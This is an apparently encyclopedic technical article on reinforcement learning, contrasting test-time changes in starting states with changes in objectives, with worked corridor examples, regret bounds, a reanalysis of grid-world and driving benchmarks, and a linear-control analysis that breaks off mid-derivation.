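# Changed starting states and changed objectives at test time in reinforcement learning

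## What the two changes are and how they differ formally

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, controls something such as a robot arm or a character in a game. After each action, it receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in the current situation, to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers then deploy the policy, often without further learning.

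A robot can face two kinds of change at test time. In an initial-state shift, it starts in a new situation, such as in another corner of the room, with its arm folded awkwardly, or in front of a glass mug when every training mug was ceramic. What counts as success stays the same. In an objective shift, the room is exactly as it was in training, but the user wants something else, such as the plate instead of the mug. A bystander who watches the robot fail may not be able to tell which shift occurred, but the two change different parts of the mathematical problem and need different fixes.

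### How to score a policy

Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P, a reward function r and an initial-state distribution μ. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. μ(s) is the probability that an episode, one run of the task, begins in state s. A state covers the whole scene, so μ also describes where the furniture stands at the start.

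Rewards that come sooner count for more. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that the discounted return of an episode is

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The value V(π, s) is the return that policy π collects on average when the episode begins in state s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the performance of a policy as the average of these values over the starting states:

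J(π) = Σₛ μ(s) · V(π, s)

An initial-state shift replaces μ in the formula with a new distribution μ′. The value of each state under a fixed policy stays the same, and only the weights in the average change. An objective shift replaces r with r′, which can change the value of every state but leaves the weights the same.

The transition rule can also change, as when a floor gets slippery or a joint jams, but such dynamics shifts are a separate problem. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for them, in which friction, gravity or the robot's limbs change while the reward function and the initial-state distribution stay fixed.

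### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other moves give 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and in training the robot always starts in cell 3. Its best option is to move right twice. The reward comes on the second step, so it is discounted once and the return is 0.9.

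Now let the robot start in cell 1. It needs four steps, the reward comes three steps late, and the best possible return is 0.9³ = 0.729. The right policy is still "go right". But a robot that starts in cell 3 and walks right never enters cells 1 and 2, so the training score does not depend on the actions there. Take a policy that goes right in cells 3 and 4 and left in cells 1 and 2. It earns a perfect 0.9 in training. Started from cell 1, it pushes against the wall forever and earns 0. (A learner that explores will stray into cell 2 now and then and pick up something about it. How much it picks up is a matter of the exploration scheme, and of luck.)

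If the start returns to cell 3 and the reward moves to cell 1, the best return is again 0.9, earned by taking two steps left. The trained policy goes right and earns 0. Starting equally often in every cell while training on the old task would not help. The policy would learn to go right from everywhere, which is now the wrong direction, and would still earn 0.

A drop in return at test time does not always mean that the policy has failed. In the corridor, moving the start to cell 1 lowers even an optimal policy's return from 0.9 to 0.729, because the goal is further away. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where "zero-shot" means without further learning after the change, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the generalisation gap as the return in training minus the return in testing. They warn that a policy that acts at random will have a gap of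 about zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when the training and testing reward functions are not comparable. Regret, the best return available in the new situation minus the return the policy actually gets, is a better measure for both shifts. In cell 1, the optimal policy has a regret of 0 and the wall-pusher has a regret of 0.729.

### Why the start does not change the right policy

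Write V⋆(s) for the best value that any policy can reach from state s. These best values satisfy an equation that ties each state to the states that can follow it:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V⋆(s′) ]

In words, the optimal value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. The equation contains r, P and γ, but not μ. A robot's best action in a kitchen doorway is therefore the same whether it started there or came from the hall, and however often robots start in doorways.

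So there is a single policy that is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls it uniformly optimal and distinguishes it from a policy that is optimal for one particular μ. The latter may take bad actions in states that an episode from μ never visits. The wall-pusher is optimal in this weaker sense. If μ gives every state positive probability, any policy that is optimal for μ is also uniformly optimal.

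The main difference is that only an objective shift can change the optimal policy. An initial-state shift leaves it unchanged, so a policy that fails after one does so because training did not determine its actions in the states it now reaches. This is a failure of coverage, the degree to which the states visited in training include those visited after deployment. An objective shift changes the reward function r, which appears in the Bellman optimality equation, so the optimal action can change in any state, even one that training visited many times.

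A changed objective can change the optimal policy, but it need not. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. A user who values the mug twice as much therefore wants the same behaviour. The theorem assumes that rewards continue forever, so adding a constant can change the optimal policy in tasks that end early. If we add 1 to every reward in the corridor and cell 5 still ends the episode, the direct walk from cell 3 returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever returns 10.

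### Where the asymmetry breaks down

The argument holds when the agent sees the full state, can freely choose its action in each state, and has no budget that links its choices in different states. If any of these conditions fails, the best policy can depend on μ.

When the state is hidden, the best policy can depend on the initial-state distribution μ. For example, the robot might start in cell 2 or cell 4, with the reward in cell 3 and no sensor to show which cell it is in. Its only information for choosing the first move is then μ. If it guesses the correct direction, it earns 1 at once. If it guesses wrong, it hits the end cell, turns round and arrives two steps late, earning 0.81. When four in five starts are in cell 2, going right first averages 0.962 and going left first averages 0.848. When four in five are in cell 4, the two averages swap, so going left first is better.

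Restricting the set of policies has a similar effect. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) considers a player whose coarse map groups several states together and who must take the same action in all of them. The best shared action depends on how much time the player spends in each state, and hence on where it starts. A neural network is a milder case because it computes its actions in all states from one set of weights. If it is too small to get every state right, training will mainly fit the states reached from μ.

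Cost constraints give the clearest case in which changing the starting states can change the optimal action in a state. Suppose that a delivery robot starts at door A or door B, and that each door has a short route that scratches the floor (cost 1) and a long one that does not (cost 0). The average cost per episode must stay at or below 0.5, and the short route saves more time from A than from B. If both doors are equally likely, the robot should always take the short route from A and never from B. If every episode starts at A, that policy exceeds the limit, and the best remaining choice is to take each route from A with probability 0.5. The optimal choice at A changes even though the routes from A, their costs and the time they take stay the same. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a similar two-state example, in which the optimal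 policy is almost always randomised and its probabilities depend on the starting distribution. This happens because, as *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains, one cannot choose the optimal actions for different states independently under a shared limit.

In constrained problems, then, a change in the starting distribution can require solving the problem again. In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use one solution for the old distribution to derive upper bounds on the best value under a new one. An engineer can use these bounds to check whether the existing policy is still good enough before solving the problem again. Tercan and Ozay also point out that a policy that remembers its starting state could be optimal for every starting state, but finding it requires solving a separate problem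 for each one.

### Two bounds on the loss

Back in the fully observed, unconstrained case, one can put numbers on both kinds of loss. For a trained policy π, call L(s) = V⋆(s) − V(π, s) the shortfall in state s. It is never negative, since V⋆(s) is the most that any policy can get from s. The training regret is the average shortfall under μ, and the regret after an initial-state shift is the average under μ′. Multiply and divide by μ(s):

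Σₛ μ′(s) L(s) = Σₛ [μ′(s)/μ(s)] · μ(s) L(s) ≤ maxₛ [μ′(s)/μ(s)] · Σₛ μ(s) L(s)

The regret under the new starts is at most the training regret multiplied by the largest ratio μ′/μ. If a starting state is ten times as common after deployment as in training, a small error there can contribute up to ten times as much regret.

The corridor shows that the bound can be exact. If training starts in cell 1 with probability 0.1 and in cell 3 otherwise, the wall-pusher now has a training regret of 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.0729. If every test episode starts in cell 1, the ratio is 10 and the bound is 10 × 0.0729 = 0.729, which equals the true regret.

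Where μ(s) is zero and μ′(s) is not, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This was the case in the original corridor, where training regret was 0 and the new start was never used in training. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) defines the mismatch between two starting distributions in this way and notes that it is finite only if the training distribution covers every state that the new one can produce. The new distribution does not have to cover every training state. If training starts are uniform, the mismatch is at most the number of states. That limit is small for a corridor, but for a robot that works from camera images it is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

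A policy also learns in the states it visits after the start. If the trained policy reaches state s at step t with probability p, its shortfall in s is at most the training regret divided by γᵗp, because any value it loses from s onward also reduces the return, discounted by γᵗ, of the training episodes that reach s. In the corridor, no training episode started in cell 4, but every episode crossed it, so the policy is safe there. Research on learning algorithms also takes visited states into account. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) measures the difficulty of exploration by comparing the states that a policy, usually the optimal one, would visit from the starts of interest with the starts used in training.

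For an objective shift the argument is different. Suppose that the old and new reward functions differ by at most ε for any state and action. Any fixed policy then gains or loses at most ε per step, and so its value changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Now let π be the old optimal policy and π′ the new one, and write V for values under the old reward and V′ for values under the new. The loss from keeping π splits into three parts:

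V′(π′, s) − V′(π, s) = [V′(π′, s) − V(π′, s)] + [V(π′, s) − V(π, s)] + [V(π, s) − V′(π, s)]

The outer brackets each compare one policy under two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1−γ). The middle bracket is at most zero because π was the best policy under the old reward. The old optimal policy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a related two-step argument to bound the loss from reusing one task's policy in another. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) states the ε/(1−γ) step as a lemma for an arbitrary policy.

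No smaller bound holds in general. For example, a policy is trained with two levers that each give a reward of 0.5 per pull, and it always pulls the left one. After training, the left lever gives 0.4 and the right one 0.6, so each reward has changed by 0.1. The policy now gets 0.2 less per pull than it would from the right lever, which adds up to 2 at γ = 0.9. This equals the bound, 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The bound is useless in the corridor, where moving the reward gives ε = 1 and a bound of 20, although no episode can earn more than 1.

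As long as μ covers the new starting states, the regret after an initial-state shift goes to zero as the training regret does. By contrast, the bound for a changed reward, 2ε/(1−γ), does not include training regret, because it applies to a policy that is optimal for the old reward. An imperfect policy adds its own shortfall to that bound.

### Two published definitions

Both shifts have names in the research literature, though the names and their definitions vary. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) consider a policy that trains on one set of initial states with a reward R and then runs on another set with a reward R′. They call the change of initial states a state shift and the change from R to R′ a reward shift. In their example of a state shift, a household robot that met only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory crashes when its owner sends it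 for a glass one. In their example of a reward shift, a robot trained to fetch apples belongs to someone who says "get the fruit" and would be happy with any fruit. The policies in their experiments learned by imitating demonstrations, not by trial and error, so the training reward is the one that the demonstrations express.

In this scheme the two shifts are interdependent. The glass matters if the owner regards a glass vessel as a cup and wanted a mug. Otherwise it is a task-irrelevant change, which should not alter what the robot does. Nobody can sort changes of scene into relevant and irrelevant without knowing R′, so Peng and colleagues ask the users.

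Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the machinery instead. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step, with o for the agent's observation, as a product of five factors:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor has its own source. The initial-state distribution supplies the state at the start of an episode, and the previous step supplies it after that. The observation mechanism turns the state into what the agent sees, and the policy implementation turns that into an action. The policy implementation can change without any new learning, for example when engineers move the policy to hardware with lower numerical precision. The other two sources are the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. In this usage, a distributional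 shift requires a change in at least one of the five sources.

That rule excludes something many researchers call a shift. If a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and then reaches states that the recordings barely contain, Wibowo and colleagues consider this a coverage gap rather than a shift, because the world that produces the states has not changed. An initial-state shift is a change in the world, and it does harm when training covered the new starting states poorly.

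The two schemes agree on the glass mug, since Wibowo and colleagues count the fixed appearance and layout of a scene as part of the initial state. They assign lights that move during the episode to the dynamics, and a moved camera to the observation mechanism. They apply this scheme to earlier benchmark results on Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic hand. A method called VRL3 succeeded in about 90% of attempts in the training scene, a figure they read off published learning curves. It succeeded in none when the background, objects and table had new colours, even though the correct hand movements were the same.

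### When the goal is part of the state

The two changes are easy to tell apart when the reward function is defined separately from the state, but less so when the state includes the goal. Many policies are goal-conditioned, meaning they receive their goal as an input alongside the state. For such a policy, the state in the corridor example can be defined as a pair, the robot's cell and the goal cell, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal cell. Training episodes start in state (3, 5). When the reward moves to cell 1, new episodes start in (3, 1), so the initial state has changed but the reward function has not.

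In a contextual MDP, the framework on which Kirk and colleagues build their whole survey, any new goal is formally a new starting state. The state has an ordinary part and a context that is fixed for the episode, such as a level number, a patient or a destination, and the initial-state distribution draws both. *Explore-Go* (2024) studies a setting where tasks differ only in their starting state, and describes it as common in generalisation research, including several environments from the widely used Procgen and Minigrid benchmarks. A new context can also change both the objective and the distribution of ordinary starting states. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the reward function and the initial-state distribution both depend on the context.

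The same change can therefore be classified under either heading. Kirk and colleagues, in applying their formalism to self-driving cars, describe the destination as a context that controls the reward function. Wibowo and colleagues classify experiments with moved targets as initial-state shifts, on the grounds that the reward rule is the same for every task. They do the same for a simulated running robot that must reach target velocities it did not train on. They classify a study as a reward shift when the reward function itself switches during the interaction, and the reward shift in their own grid-world experiments changes the sizes of the penalties and prizes but not the target's location. The classification of mazes also varies. Wibowo and colleagues count a new maze layout as an initial-state shift, whereas Lyu and colleagues count new layouts with the same start and goal as dynamics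 shifts.

The asymmetry remains when the goal is treated as part of the state, but it now depends on whether the policy takes the goal as an input. Among policies that do, one is optimal from every pair of cell and goal, and a new goal is a problem of coverage. In the example, μ gave (3, 1) a probability of zero, and training on both goals would have fixed the failure. A policy without the goal input, like the robot without a position sensor, cannot observe part of the state. It has to use the same action in (3, 5) and (3, 1), where the right moves are opposite, so no amount of training can make it correct in both. Relabelling an objective shift as an initial-state shift therefore helps only when the policy takes the goal as an input and has been trained on enough different goals.

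In practice, we can tell the two changes apart by asking whether the user would judge the same film of the robot in its room differently after the change. If so, the objective has changed. A robot running at 2 metres per second succeeds when the user wants 2 and fails when the user wants 3, however the problem is formalized. If the task is to reach the red ball and somebody has moved the ball, the old film no longer matches the room, but success still means reaching the ball, so only the starting state has changed.

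### Who tells the agent

The effect of an objective shift depends greatly on how it reaches the agent. In the corridor, suppose the start stays in cell 3 and the reward moves from cell 5 to cell 1.

If the user tells the agent that the goal is now cell 1, a goal-conditioned policy trained on both ends turns left and earns the full 0.9. An agent with a model of the corridor could also solve the optimality equation again using the new reward function. Telling the agent doesn't guarantee success, though. If cell 5 was the only goal used in training, the input "1" is unfamiliar and the coverage problem returns. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which agents with direct access to the context did not always do better than agents trained across many contexts without it.

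Suppose instead that the agent knows the reward is at one end or the other and must find out which. Its best strategy is to try one end and turn back if nothing happens. If the reward is at cell 1 and the agent tries cell 5 first, it reaches the reward on its sixth step and earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. That is 0.31 less than it would have earned by going straight to cell 1. To lose no more than this, the policy needs a memory of what it has already tried and some evidence about the objective after deployment, such as a reward signal, a demonstration, or a correction from the user. For certain families of contextual MDPs, no zero-shot method, which must act without such evidence, can find the best policy for each member, though it can be possible with a few trials in the new task. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this impossibility result,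 first shown in 2023, to policies that learn from fixed datasets.

In the remaining case, the agent does not detect that anything has changed. It walks to cell 5, earns 0, and keeps doing so. Peng and colleagues assume this situation, with both shifts unknown to the policy and to the user, who sees a robot fail and cannot say why. Nothing triggers test-time adaptation (any change to the policy, its inputs or its memory after deployment) in this case until somebody notices the failure.

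Such a change can be hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. It sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the change can be detected only when the agent moves. Wibowo and colleagues leave the general problem to future research, which is to work out from the data alone which source has changed.

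An objective shift can be even harder to detect than a new starting position, which at least alters what a working sensor picks up. When only the reward function changes, and the policy does not take in rewards after training, four of the five factors stay the same and the fifth, the reward, never reaches the robot. Its observations and actions therefore have exactly the same distribution as before the change.

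## Both changes tested in one grid world

Wibowo and colleagues made both changes in the same small grid world and let the agent keep learning afterwards. They had found no earlier study that changed each of their five components in turn, in one environment, while the agent was still learning.

The world is a 30 by 30 grid with ten fixed obstacles and one target. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. If it tries to move into a wall or an obstacle, it stays where it is. It sees only a square patch of cells around itself, where it can distinguish walls, obstacles and the target.

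Three standard algorithms learn the task. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to predict the return of each action, picks the action with the highest prediction, and learns from stored past steps. A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts the policy directly, using fresh experience and a second network that estimates the return from each state. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is similar but limits how much one update can change the policy.

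Each run lasts 400 episodes, and one component changes after episode 250. In the initial-state shift, the agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom, while the target and obstacles stay in place. In the reward shift, the rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target change from (−0.0001, −10, +10) to (−0.1, −1, +1). The other three conditions make the obstacles move, shift the agent's view by one cell, or round the numbers it uses to pick actions. Wibowo and colleagues ran each algorithm five times under each condition and five times with no change.

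### How the adaptation score works

Wibowo and colleagues sum up each recovery in a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1. They compute it from the success rate, which they plot as a moving average over the preceding 50 episodes. Five quantities go into the score:

- Zpre, the mean success rate over the 50 episodes before the change
- Zpost, the mean over the 150 episodes after it
- Zend, the success rate at the last episode
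- G, the gain from the lowest point after the change to the last episode
- T, the number of episodes from the change until the success rate, having passed its lowest point, reaches 0.90

T is 150 if the agent needs to recover and never reaches 0.90. It is 0 if the success rate never falls below Zpre, or never falls below 0.90. The first step combines performance before and after the change:

F = Zpost + (1 − Zpost)/(2 − Zpost) · (Zpre − Zpost)

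The second step brings in the final success rate and a penalty for slow recovery:

score = √(F · Zend) / [1 + (T/150) · (1 − G) · (1 − Zend)]

For PPO under the reward shift, the averages over the five runs are Zpre = 0.734, Zpost = 0.679, Zend = 0.620, G = 0.120 and T = 90. Then F = 0.679 + (0.321/1.321) × 0.055 = 0.692. The numerator is √(0.692 × 0.620) = 0.655 and the denominator is 1 + 0.6 × 0.88 × 0.38 = 1.201, so the score is about 0.55. The published value, 0.544, differs slightly because Wibowo and colleagues scored each run separately and then averaged the scores. The difference is larger in other rows. For A2C under the reward shift, the averages give 0.539, while the published score is 0.605.

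The averages can also hide differences between runs. For example, PPO's mean recovery time of exactly 90 episodes could come from three runs that never recovered (150 each) and two that needed no recovery (0 each).

### Which algorithm came out ahead

| Algorithm | Change | Success before | Mean success after | Success at end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Initial state | 0.958 | 0.553 | 0.484 | 0.449 |
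| DQN | Reward | 0.958 | 0.747 | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| A2C | Initial state | 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.808 | 0.716 |
| A2C | Reward | 0.813 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| PPO | Initial state | 0.733 | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.569 |
| PPO | Reward | 0.734 | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.544 |

DQN scores highest of the three algorithms under the reward shift and the moving obstacles, but lowest under the new start, where A2C leads. PPO leads under the displaced view and the rounded numbers. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on which component changed. Testing only one component would favour whichever algorithm suits it, so they argue that a claim of robustness should name the changes tested.

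DQN ranks last under the new start and first under the new rewards whether it is judged by the score, by mean success after the change, or by success at the end. The order of A2C and PPO under the new rewards is less certain, since PPO is higher on both success measures but A2C has the higher score. This is partly because F increases with the success rate before the change, and A2C was doing better than PPO before episode 250.

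Results varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several of the differences between algorithms are small relative to this variation. With five runs each, the gap of 0.267 between A2C and DQN under the new start is more reliable than the gap of 0.061 between A2C and PPO under the new rewards, but neither is a precise estimate. The algorithms were also at different stages of learning when the change came. DQN already succeeded in about 96% of episodes, whereas PPO succeeded in about 73% and was still improving, so PPO's later results combine recovery from the change with ordinary learning.

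DQN's average success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.687 with no change, 0.594 with the reward shift and 0.522 with the initial-state shift. The first 250 episodes are the same in every condition, so the whole difference comes from the last 150, where the reward shift lowered DQN's success rate by about 25 percentage points and the new start lowered it by about 44. This does not show that new starts are harder than new rewards in general, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of the two changes, moving the start to another side and dividing the prize by ten.

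### What the reward change tested

The reward shift in this experiment is an odd way to represent a user who wants something else, because the agent is still supposed to reach the same target in the same cell. Only the sizes of the rewards and penalties change. The reward for the target and the penalty for an obstacle are a tenth of what they were, and the penalty for each step is a thousand times as large. Relative to the target reward, the step penalty is now 10,000 times as large as before.

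Whether this changes the best policy depends on the penalty for standing still. If it equals the penalty for moving, the best policy is still to take the quickest route to the target that avoids the obstacles. If there is no penalty for standing still, the total penalty for reaching a target more than about ten steps away exceeds the reward. The best policy under the new rewards is then to stand still, which the success rate would count as failure. Either way, the experiment does not have the agent learn to reach something new.

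If each policy had been frozen at episode 250, it would have kept roughly its old success rate under the reward shift, because the grid and the start were unchanged and the policy does not take the reward as an input. All three learners did worse than that. DQN's success rate fell from 0.958 to 0.747, A2C's from 0.813 to 0.626 and PPO's from 0.734 to 0.679. The drop therefore came from learning on the new rewards. DQN, for instance, had learned to predict returns of up to 10 and had to lower these predictions to about 1, while its replay buffer may still have held the old rewards. Its success rate declined gradually before partly recovering, as expected if learning caused the drop.

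If the objective really changed, the frozen policy would be the one to fail. A closer test would put a red target and a blue target in the grid and move the reward from red to blue after episode 250. A frozen policy would keep walking to the red target. The actual experiment therefore provides evidence about how the three algorithms handle rescaled rewards, but very little about how they handle a new goal.

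The initial-state shift matches its label more closely, but it also has a complication. In the open middle of the grid, with no wall, obstacle or target in view, every patch looks the same. An agent there may need to go up if it came from the bottom but left if it came from the right, and a policy that acts only on what it currently sees cannot do both. This is the hidden-state exception from the previous section, in which the best policy depends on where episodes begin. DQN may therefore have struggled with the new start both because it lacked practice on the right side of the grid and because it had to unlearn a habit that was correct for the old starts.

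### The first episode after the change

Wibowo and colleagues also report "immediate impact", which is meant to measure how well a policy generalises before it learns from the new conditions. It is the success rate at the first episode after the change minus the rate at the last episode before it. For the new start, it is −0.020 for DQN and −0.004 for both A2C and PPO. For the new rewards, it is 0.000 for DQN, −0.004 for A2C and +0.004 for PPO. These figures appear to show that the changes had little immediate effect on the policies' performance.

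They cannot show that, because the success rate is a 50-episode moving average. Each new episode replaces the oldest in the window, so it can change the average by at most 1/50, or 0.02. A policy that went from perfect success to complete failure would have an immediate impact of −0.02.

Under the new start, DQN's mean over five runs is −0.020, which is possible only if every run failed its first episode from the right side and a success dropped out of the window in each. This is consistent with a total collapse, but five episodes are too few to establish one. A value of 0.004 in either direction corresponds to a net difference of one episode in one of the five runs. For the reward shift, such a difference can only be chance, because nothing that affects the policy's behaviour had changed yet.

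The averaging also blurs the later measures. For 49 episodes after the change, the window still contains results from before it, and these make up about a sixth of the mean success "after" the change. Measuring the immediate effect would require freezing the policy at episode 250 and running it many times from the new starts.

### Driving tests and other benchmarks

Wibowo and colleagues take their zero-shot evidence from published benchmarks. One is *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which includes driving tests in the simulator CARLA. Agents learned to drive on highways from camera images, and were then tested without further training in other weather and light, and on narrow roads, in tunnels and on roundabouts. Wibowo and colleagues read each algorithm's final training return off the published learning curves and calculated what share of it was lost in each test, so the percentages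 are approximate.

Weather, light and road layout all count here as part of the initial state. The ranking of algorithms changes even within that one component. An algorithm called SVEA, which trains on altered copies of its camera images, did slightly better in the easiest new weather than in training (a return of 98 versus about 90). It lost about 76% of its training return in the hardest weather and 96% on the new roads. SRM, which blanks out some of the spatial frequencies in its training images, lost 3%, 51% and 86% in the same three tests.

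The steadiest algorithm was DrQ, another method that trains on altered images. It never lost more than 58%, while each of the other six lost over 85% in at least one test. But DrQ also had the lowest training return of the seven, about 38, while five of the others reached 87 to 93. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed to nearly the same distribution of actions whatever the camera showed. Such a policy would lose little when the view changed. DrQ earned the highest return on the new roads, but that was only 16.

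The classification is also open to dispute. Yuan and colleagues write that changes in scene structure also alter the transition probabilities, and their new weather includes wet and slippery roads, which would be a dynamics shift if the simulated tyres lose grip. They describe the weather in the road-layout test as heavy rain at sunset in one place and as the training weather in another. Rain alone is unlikely to explain the result, since SRM lost 86% on the new roads but only 32% in the weather tests that included heavy rain at sunset. None of these tests changes what the driver is supposed to do.

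Wibowo and colleagues also re-examined results from Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark that can disturb an agent's observations, actions and rewards. On a simulated running robot, PPO earned a return of 5751 without disturbance. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut this to 901 when added to the observations and to 3790 when added to the actions. When noise was added to the reward during training but not during the test, the return rose to 6812. Because this result compares two differently trained policies, it does not show how one policy copes with a changed reward. Adding noise to the reward also does not give the agent a new goal.

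*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, supports the general conclusion about rankings. Chen and colleagues trained 20 algorithms with five random seeds each, froze them and tested them under 220 kinds of disturbance. In a separate comparison of individual shifts, algorithms did not reliably do best under the kind of change they were designed for, and their ranking depended on the task and the specific disturbance. Chen and colleagues also moved the goal in a task where a simulated arm pushes an object, which lowered their strongest algorithms' scores by about a quarter. Even this change, like the moved ball in the previous section, is closer to a new starting state than to a new objective.

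## A linear controller trained from too few starting states

The grid-world and driving results don't explain why a policy works from one new starting state and fails from another, because nobody can work out by hand what a deep network will do in a state it didn't encounter in training. That calculation is possible for a linear controller. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) examines when a controller trained from a few starting states also works from others. This is a pure initial-state shift, tested zero-shot. The answer depends on which states the system reaches during training.

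### The system and its cost

The state is a vector x of D numbers, such as the errors in a machine's position and speed, and the aim is to bring all of them to zero. At each step the state changes according to

xₕ₊₁ = A xₕ + B uₕ

The matrix A describes how the state x changes without control, u is the control, and B describes how the control affects the state. A linear controller sets u = Kx for some matrix K, so each step multiplies the state by A + BK. Engineers call a policy a controller, and they usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward.

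In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory, the cost adds up the squared size of the state and the squared size of the control over H steps, the horizon. Razin and colleagues remove the charge for control and assume that the control can push the state in every direction. The cost from a start x₀ is then

‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_H‖²

No controller can change the first term. The best controller makes every other term zero by sending the state to zero in one step, so K is optimal from x₀ exactly when (A + BK)x₀ = 0.

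If the training starts point in D independent directions, this condition leaves only one controller, K = −B⁻¹A, which is optimal from every start. With fewer directions, infinitely many controllers reach the lowest possible training cost. They all agree on the training starts and, because they are linear, on any linear combination of them. In the remaining directions, the training cost does not constrain them. The coverage bound from the first section is infinite for starts in those directions, so it does not distinguish good controllers from bad ones.

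It matters here that control is not penalized. When it is, the best controller cancels only part of the state's movement. Razin and colleagues work out an example with an infinite horizon and equal penalties on state and control, in which the controller removes about 62% of what the next state would be without control, leaving 38%. If A moves the state through every direction in turn, the optimally controlled system still visits all of them, so training from a single starting state determines the whole controller. If A leaves the state unchanged, the controlled state shrinks along one line, and training does not determine how the controller acts in the other directions.

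### Measuring success from new starts

To test a controller, Razin and colleagues take a set U of unit-length starts, perpendicular to one another and to every training start, that together cover all the missing directions. They define two measures:

- The optimality measure is the average of ‖(A + BK)x₀‖² over the starts in U. It shows how far the state is from zero after one step.
- The cost measure is the average cost over the starts in U minus the lowest cost any controller could achieve. It covers the whole episode.

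Both measures are zero only if the controller is optimal from every start in U. Razin and colleagues use a baseline controller that is perfect on the training starts and applies no control in the perpendicular directions. Dividing a measure by its value for the baseline gives 1 if training didn't help on the new starts and 0 if the controller is optimal from all of them.

### What a gradient step changes

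Policy gradient methods improve a controller by small steps in the direction that lowers the training cost fastest. Here K starts at zero, and each step subtracts the gradient of the cost multiplied by a step size η. For one training start the gradient has the form

G₀ x₀x₀ᵀ + G₁ x₁x₁ᵀ + … + G_H₋₁ x_H₋₁x_H₋₁ᵀ

where x₀, x₁ and so on are the states the system visits in that episode, and each matrix G reflects how the later costs respond to the control at that point. If a state v is perpendicular to all the visited states, every product xₕᵀv is zero. The step therefore leaves the control at v unchanged, and because K started at zero, the control at v stays zero.

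Razin and colleagues show in the first half of Proposition 1 that if the training episodes never leave the directions spanned by the starting states, the optimality measure equals the baseline's at every stage of training.

In the states the system visits, a gradient step tends to bring the next state closer to zero. Apart from the fixed first term, the training cost is the sum of ‖(A + BK)x‖² over visited states, so lowering the cost usually means lowering these terms. Razin and colleagues offer this as intuition and prove it only in particular systems. Most of the useful visits come early in training, when the controller is still poor and the system moves in new directions. Once training is finished, the controller sends every training start straight to zero, so the system no longer reaches new directions.

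A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to settle on one solution among many that fit the training data equally well. In this problem, the bias favours controllers that also handle the states the system passed through during training.

### Two dimensions by hand

Let the state be a two-dimensional vector, and let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). B is the identity matrix, the horizon is 2, and training always starts from e₁.

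Suppose first that A is also the identity, so that the state never moves without control. The first training episode then visits e₁ three times. After one gradient step of size 1/6, the controller sends e₁ to zero and training is finished. Training never visited e₂, so the controller does nothing there, and a state that starts at e₂ stays there. The optimality measure is 1 and the cost measure is 2, the same as for the baseline. More generally, the second half of Proposition 1 shows that when A and B are both the identity, the optimality measure stays at 1 and the cost measure at H for any incomplete set of training starts.

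Now let A swap the two directions, so that an uncontrolled episode runs e₁, e₂, e₁. Under control, the system sends e₁ to p times e₂, and e₂ to q times e₁, with p = q = 1 before training. The training cost is

1 + p² + p²q²

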